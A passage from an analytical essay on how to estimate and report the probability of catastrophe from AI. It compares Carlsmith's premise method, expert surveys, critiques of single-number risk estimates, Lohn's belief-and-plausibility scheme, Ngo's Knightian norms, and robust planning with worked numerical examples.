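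The items are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose the six steps to disaster all depend on whether AI is hard to control. There is a two-thirds chance that it is, in which case each step is 95% likely, and a one-third chance that it isn't, in which case each is 50% likely. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all six is now about 50%. The table also applies the same reasoning to six conditions for safety, and shows what happens if all six items always succeed or fail together:

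| | Independent | Shared cause | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster, from six steps to disaster | 26% | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of disaster, from six conditions for safety | 74% | 50% | 20% |

Anyone who ignores dependence therefore pushes the answer towards their own default. (The 50% in the middle column comes from the numbers in the example and is not an estimate of the risk from AI.)

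Carlsmith's method allows for dependence between premises in principle, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In practice, someone judging the fifth premise has to picture a world where AI has already done $1 trillion of damage and earlier precautions have failed, which is hard to imagine. Carlsmith warns that people may not adjust their probabilities enough for this, and that they may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so that a longer list produces a lower answer. He tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits that he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

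He also points out that a single overall guess can rest on the same steps without showing them, and that some outcomes do require many things to happen. A list at least lets critics see which assumption they reject. In the final medians from 2023, both groups gave powerful AI about a 90% chance by 2100. If five further premises, all equally likely, stood between that and a catastrophe, the median sceptic would have to give each about 27% and the median concerned participant about 74%. Neither figure sounds extreme, yet the resulting risks, 0.12% and 20%, differ by a factor of more than 160. If the disagreement is spread over several premises like this, it is less surprising that no single crux could close much of the gap.

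### Expert positions in 2026

Prominent thinkers remain in sharp disagreement. Pinker still dismisses fears that AI will destroy humanity, while Soares co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title fairly summarises his view.

Other experts look at a wider set of dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports on a study of 272 international experts, who judged information, finance and national security to be the sectors most vulnerable to most of the risks they considered. These judgements are compatible with almost any view about extinction.

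Some of the remaining difference between estimates comes from what people assume about governments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of people at a Harvard event about the book. Respondents estimated the probability that "unimpeded" AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment, not the overall probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 80% without government intervention and 5% with it, and thinks intervention is 80% likely, has an overall estimate of 20%, the same as the median concerned forecaster's in 2023.

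## Proposals to replace the single probability

When careful people disagree as widely as the two groups did in 2023, putting the same risk at 0.12% and 20%, a government has no agreed figure to act on. Some critics think governments should ignore such estimates, and others want experts to report something other than a single probability.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the principle that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. So anyone who wants to restrict the open release of AI models, for example, has to justify the probability behind the restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do that, and think all three fail.

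The first method is induction from past cases. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it is based on, which is good enough. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparable cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Deduction needs a reliable model. Astronomers have one for asteroid impacts, but nobody has a comparable one for technology and politics. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the size of an impact to its frequency.

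That leaves expert judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't reveal which forecasters exaggerate small risks. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably with the logarithmic score that the first is better.

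That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. Testing only the low forecasts is easier still. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, 1% was probably too high, because if it were right, the chance of none happening would be about 5%. So we can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. Showing that skill with ordinary rare events carries over to AI is much harder, and this difficulty is the better part of their argument.

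They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. This objection does not refute the principle about legitimacy, but that principle only determines who has to persuade whom and, like NASA's burden of proof, does not affect the size of the risk.

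### What stays in force without a number

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, using vaguer words such as "negligible". Hickman, who works for Metaculus, also thinks numbers help show how people would respond to news. In one example, a person puts the risk at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then AI helps attackers shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an event a 1% chance, and raises their estimate of the risk to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance, and raises theirs only to 10.2%.

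The example contains a mistake, because a consistent forecaster's later estimates have to average out to the present one. If the attack has a 1% chance, it can raise an estimate of one in a million to at most one in 10,000. But the mistake rather supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the first person had only promised to worry more.

In *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think*, an essay about which charities to support, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes the stronger claim that people who object that something can't be quantified, such as the suffering of shrimp, usually end up counting it as zero. Farber (2022) raises a similar worry in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, arguing that a regulatory agency may seriously skew its comparison of costs and benefits if it leaves out a catastrophe because it can't estimate the probability.

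Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion. A government that declines both to estimate the risk and to buy the safeguard acts as it would if it put the chance of the loss below one in a thousand. A commenter on Chappell's essay answered that people can suspend judgement about the consequences and decide on other grounds, such as another moral principle. The reply is fair, because declining to act doesn't require believing that the risk is small. But the existing rules stay in force in the meantime, and someone who suspends judgement still needs a reason to prefer them.

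Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) defends refusing to give a probability by appealing to the economist Frank Knight. In 1921 Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where they can't. The essay contrasts estimates of extinction with the work of John Graunt, who calculated in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six. If Graunt had been wrong, the parish records would have shown it, whereas no outcome could show that a 30% chance of extinction was wrong.

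However, no single outcome can refute a 30% chance of rain either. AI lacks a set of similar forecasts to check, though this is a matter of degree. *Risk and uncertainty* argues that the two categories are a false dichotomy and that people rarely specify the distinction well enough. Knight himself had a category for estimates made without valid statistics, which describes most estimates of extinction risk quite well.

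### Belief and plausibility

Another option is to report more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, borrows a method from the mathematician Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. Lohn asks three questions about the next roll:

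- How strong is the evidence that a star will come up? You know of one star among six sides, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this belief.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only the two blank sides rule it out, so the answer is 4/6. This is plausibility.
- How likely is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

An expert's view of a catastrophe can take the same form. Let C be the expert's certainty that it will happen, N the certainty that it won't, and I the ignorance that remains, so that the three add up to 1. Then:

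belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

| | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| Expert with no ignorance | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert with almost total ignorance | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The two experts give the same probability for different reasons. The first thinks there is nothing left to learn, so more research would be pointless. The second has hardly any evidence either way, so a policymaker might sensibly pay for more research before doing anything expensive.

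Lohn also shows that people could disagree about the probability of a catastrophe while agreeing on the evidence for it. The values [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] give a probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give 25%, though belief, the first number, is the same in both. These probabilities are roughly the sceptical and concerned groups' starting medians in 2023. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups for their beliefs in this form. Lohn thinks, based on their stated arguments, that their beliefs probably did differ.

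The formula for probability is the weakest part of the scheme, because it discards ignorance. Another common rule divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, which makes the ignorant expert's probability 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%, where Lohn's formula gives 25%. The choice of rule matters most when there is the least evidence, which is when people would most want this method, and with no evidence at all Lohn's formula gives zero divided by zero.

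Plausibility has a different problem because it is high for any claim nobody has studied. The claim that AI will soon end all wars might also have a plausibility of 99%. Lohn expects large plausibility figures to motivate more aggressive policies, but a government that acted on plausibility alone would have to prepare for almost everything.

### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose two experts say they are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Before combining their views, an analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent ignorance, the experts have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it. The combined belief in a catastrophe is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and its plausibility is 100%.

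Suppose one expert assigns 0.15 to catastrophe, another assigns 0.20, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. The experts then partly contradict each other. Multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on safety. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or about 0.04. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts are interpreting the same evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is similar to averaging.

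| Meaning of the remainder | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of safety | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of safety | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of safety | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

The same two statements therefore give a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. An analyst can narrow this range by asking the experts what they meant, as Lohn recommends. People who study AI risk have mostly read the same arguments, so pooling is usually the best method.

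Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure, because when there is no ignorance it matches Bayes' rule with a prior of 50%. From that starting point, forecasts of 15% and 20% are both evidence against a catastrophe, and together they are stronger evidence than either alone. If everyone had started at 1%, each forecast would instead be evidence for a catastrophe. The combined odds would be (0.15/0.85) × (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.01/0.99), or about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 81%. The method therefore still relies on a prior, which it fixes at 50% regardless of what the experts believed beforehand.

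Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong when the evidence conflicts strongly. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives a brain tumour 1%. The rule gives a tumour as certain, because it is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible. Lohn accepts that strange results like this are an important shortcoming, and that experts may be less accurate at stating belief than probability, which they have practised more. The brief's most useful recommendation, which doesn't depend on any of these rules, is that policymakers should keep asking for the probability and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

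### Probabilities that depend on the framework

The essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues, more radically, that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power could not arrive at one correct probability for such an event. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same value on the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical, because measurements of the orbit lead everyone to a similar estimate.

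The essay treats a framework as a programming language. Simpler theories start with higher probabilities, and each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its starting probability. But a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. If a theory of doom takes ten more bits in one framework than in another, and its rival takes the same number in both, the starting odds between the two theories differ across the frameworks by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000.

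Suppose one framework gives 95% to a group of theories in which the risk is 50%, and 5% to a group in which it is 1%. The overall risk is about 48%. A framework that reverses the weights gives about 3.5%. New evidence can't bring these estimates closer together if both groups of theories predict it equally well, just as a quiet morning is not evidence about whether a bomb is set to go off at noon.

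So far this is correct, and it describes some disagreements about AI well. But the essay also states that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the disagreement unchanged. That holds only if neither group of theories predicts trouble in those thousand years. A theory that implies a 1% risk each year gives about a one in 23,000 chance of a thousand safe years, so it would lose nearly all its support if they occurred. The mathematical appendix defines uninformative evidence and derives what follows from it, but doesn't show that the evidence about AI is uninformative.

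The essay's second argument is that people with different frameworks can interpret the same event in opposite ways. If an AI model discovers many security flaws, one person sees capability outrunning control, while another sees a warning that will prompt governments to act. The essay models the resulting gap between their views as a random walk, so the gap may never close. That is another assumption, and the example suggests how the gap might narrow. Both people can observe whether governments act after the warning, and the second person should worry more if they don't.

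A third argument is that no finite simulation of the future can establish a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", since people might always recover later. That is right, but it doesn't affect a question such as whether fewer than a million people will be alive in 2100. Even for the question about permanent loss, the problem is serious only if borderline futures are fairly likely. If their total probability is 1%, the choice of definition can change the answer by at most one percentage point.

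The essay recommends that rivals agree in advance on early signs of catastrophe, and on whether each sign should raise or lower the estimate. This is sensible, but the 2023 collaboration had already tried something similar, and even its best question was expected to close very little of the gap between the two sides. People who must decide before any agreed sign appears still have no guidance on choosing between the estimates of 48% and 3.5%.

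### Reporting a model, or allowing for its errors

Some disagreements may arise because people are reporting different things. The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two conventions in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). Under "inside view norms", people report what their own model of the world implies. Under "Knightian norms", they first adjust for flaws and gaps in the model that they can't identify. For example, someone in 1823 trying to name the fastest-moving science of 2023 would have considered only the sciences they knew, and so would have missed computer science.

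Ngo imagines someone who tells a listener that the risk from AI is 90%, because they have found hardly any plausible way for humanity to survive. The listener assumes that this figure already allows for unknown errors, decides that nobody can predict the future that well, and stops listening. Ngo thinks the speaker should instead say that they see very few plausible paths to survival. The listener can then examine the speaker's reasons without first deciding how much to trust any model.

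For people who do want numbers, Ngo suggests three: the chance that a claim is true, the chance that it is false, and a remainder for Knightian uncertainty. Suppose someone gives catastrophe 60%, safety 10% and the remainder 30%. Ngo observes that people often add the remainder to the side that doesn't have the burden of proof. This person would then report a 60% risk if the burden is on those who predict catastrophe, but 90% if it is on those who predict safety. A single probability can therefore include a status quo default without a listener being able to tell.

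The remainder needs its own estimate. A commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that the possibility of error is reassuring only if the prior risk is low. If this person would put the risk at 10% without the model, the total is 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 63%. If they would put it at 50%, the total is 75%. The formula that Ord and his colleagues used for the collider works the same way.

Ngo's advice improves conversations, but if one expert sees few paths to survival and another sees many, an official still has to judge how far to trust each model. Ngo thinks the size of the remainder often makes little difference to what people should do, because they can't plan for possibilities they can't conceive of. That seems wrong for expensive or irreversible choices, where moving from 90% to 30% could easily change the decision.

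### Ranges, and plans that suit many futures

A forecaster can also give a range, such as 1% to 20%, without picking a number within it. Theorists call this an imprecise probability. Strictly, it is a set of probabilities that the forecaster considers reasonable, and the set should be wider when the situation is further from anything people have observed.

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, prefers to give an exact probability along with its resilience, meaning how far it might move with more work. For example, a forecaster could put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12%, and expect to move by 6 percentage points after five more hours of work. This would distinguish Lohn's two experts, since one would expect to stay at 25% and the other to move a long way. People who have to act would also still have a number to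 use. But for human extinction, unlike a famine, nobody can easily check how well the forecaster judged the resilience of their estimate.

The following example uses invented losses to show how these approaches affect a decision. A halt loses more when AI is safe because people miss its benefits. Regret is how much more an option loses than the best option would have, given how things turned out.

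| Option | Loss if AI is safe | Loss if AI is dangerous | Average loss at 0.12% risk | Average loss at 20% risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 0.1 | 20 | 90 |
| Add safeguards | 2 | 40 | 2.0 | 9.6 | 30 |
| Halt development | 35 | 10 | 35 | 30 | 35 |

Someone with a single probability can always choose, carrying on at 0.12% and adding safeguards at 20%. Someone whose range runs from 0.12% to 20% can rule out a halt, because safeguards are better than a halt at every probability in the range. But carrying on is better than safeguards below about 3% and worse above it, so the range doesn't determine which of those two to choose. Widening the range to be more honest makes such unresolved choices more common. Someone who starts with every probability between 0% and 100% can't learn from ordinary evidence, because it leaves some of those probabilities close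 to 0% and others close to 100%.

Robust planning means looking for options with acceptable results in many scenarios, without first agreeing how likely each scenario is. A planner who wants the smallest worst loss would halt development, since the worst loss from halting is 35. A planner who wants the smallest regret would add safeguards. Neither planner uses probabilities, so neither would change their advice if the chance of danger were one in a billion.

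The cautious planner's choice also depends on which scenarios are listed. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which a hostile government builds dangerous AI during the halt, so that halting loses 100 and adding safeguards loses less than 40. The planner switches to safeguards, however unlikely the new scenario is. Leaving a scenario off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

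In practice, planners leave out scenarios they consider too far-fetched, which is already a rough judgement of probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend focusing on futures that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. Cosmos Institute notes that governments fund pandemic preparation without agreeing on the chance of a pandemic. It adds that institutions can begin with cheap, reversible steps and wait for milestones before spending more.

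This works best when a plan can change. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing observable triggers for reassessing the plan, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks. Models' time horizons, as measured by METR, will reach two working weeks around May 2027 if they keep growing at their latest pace. A trigger saves time only if officials have agreed beforehand what they will do when it occurs. They may easily agree on cheap safeguards, but agreeing on a halt would again depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is.
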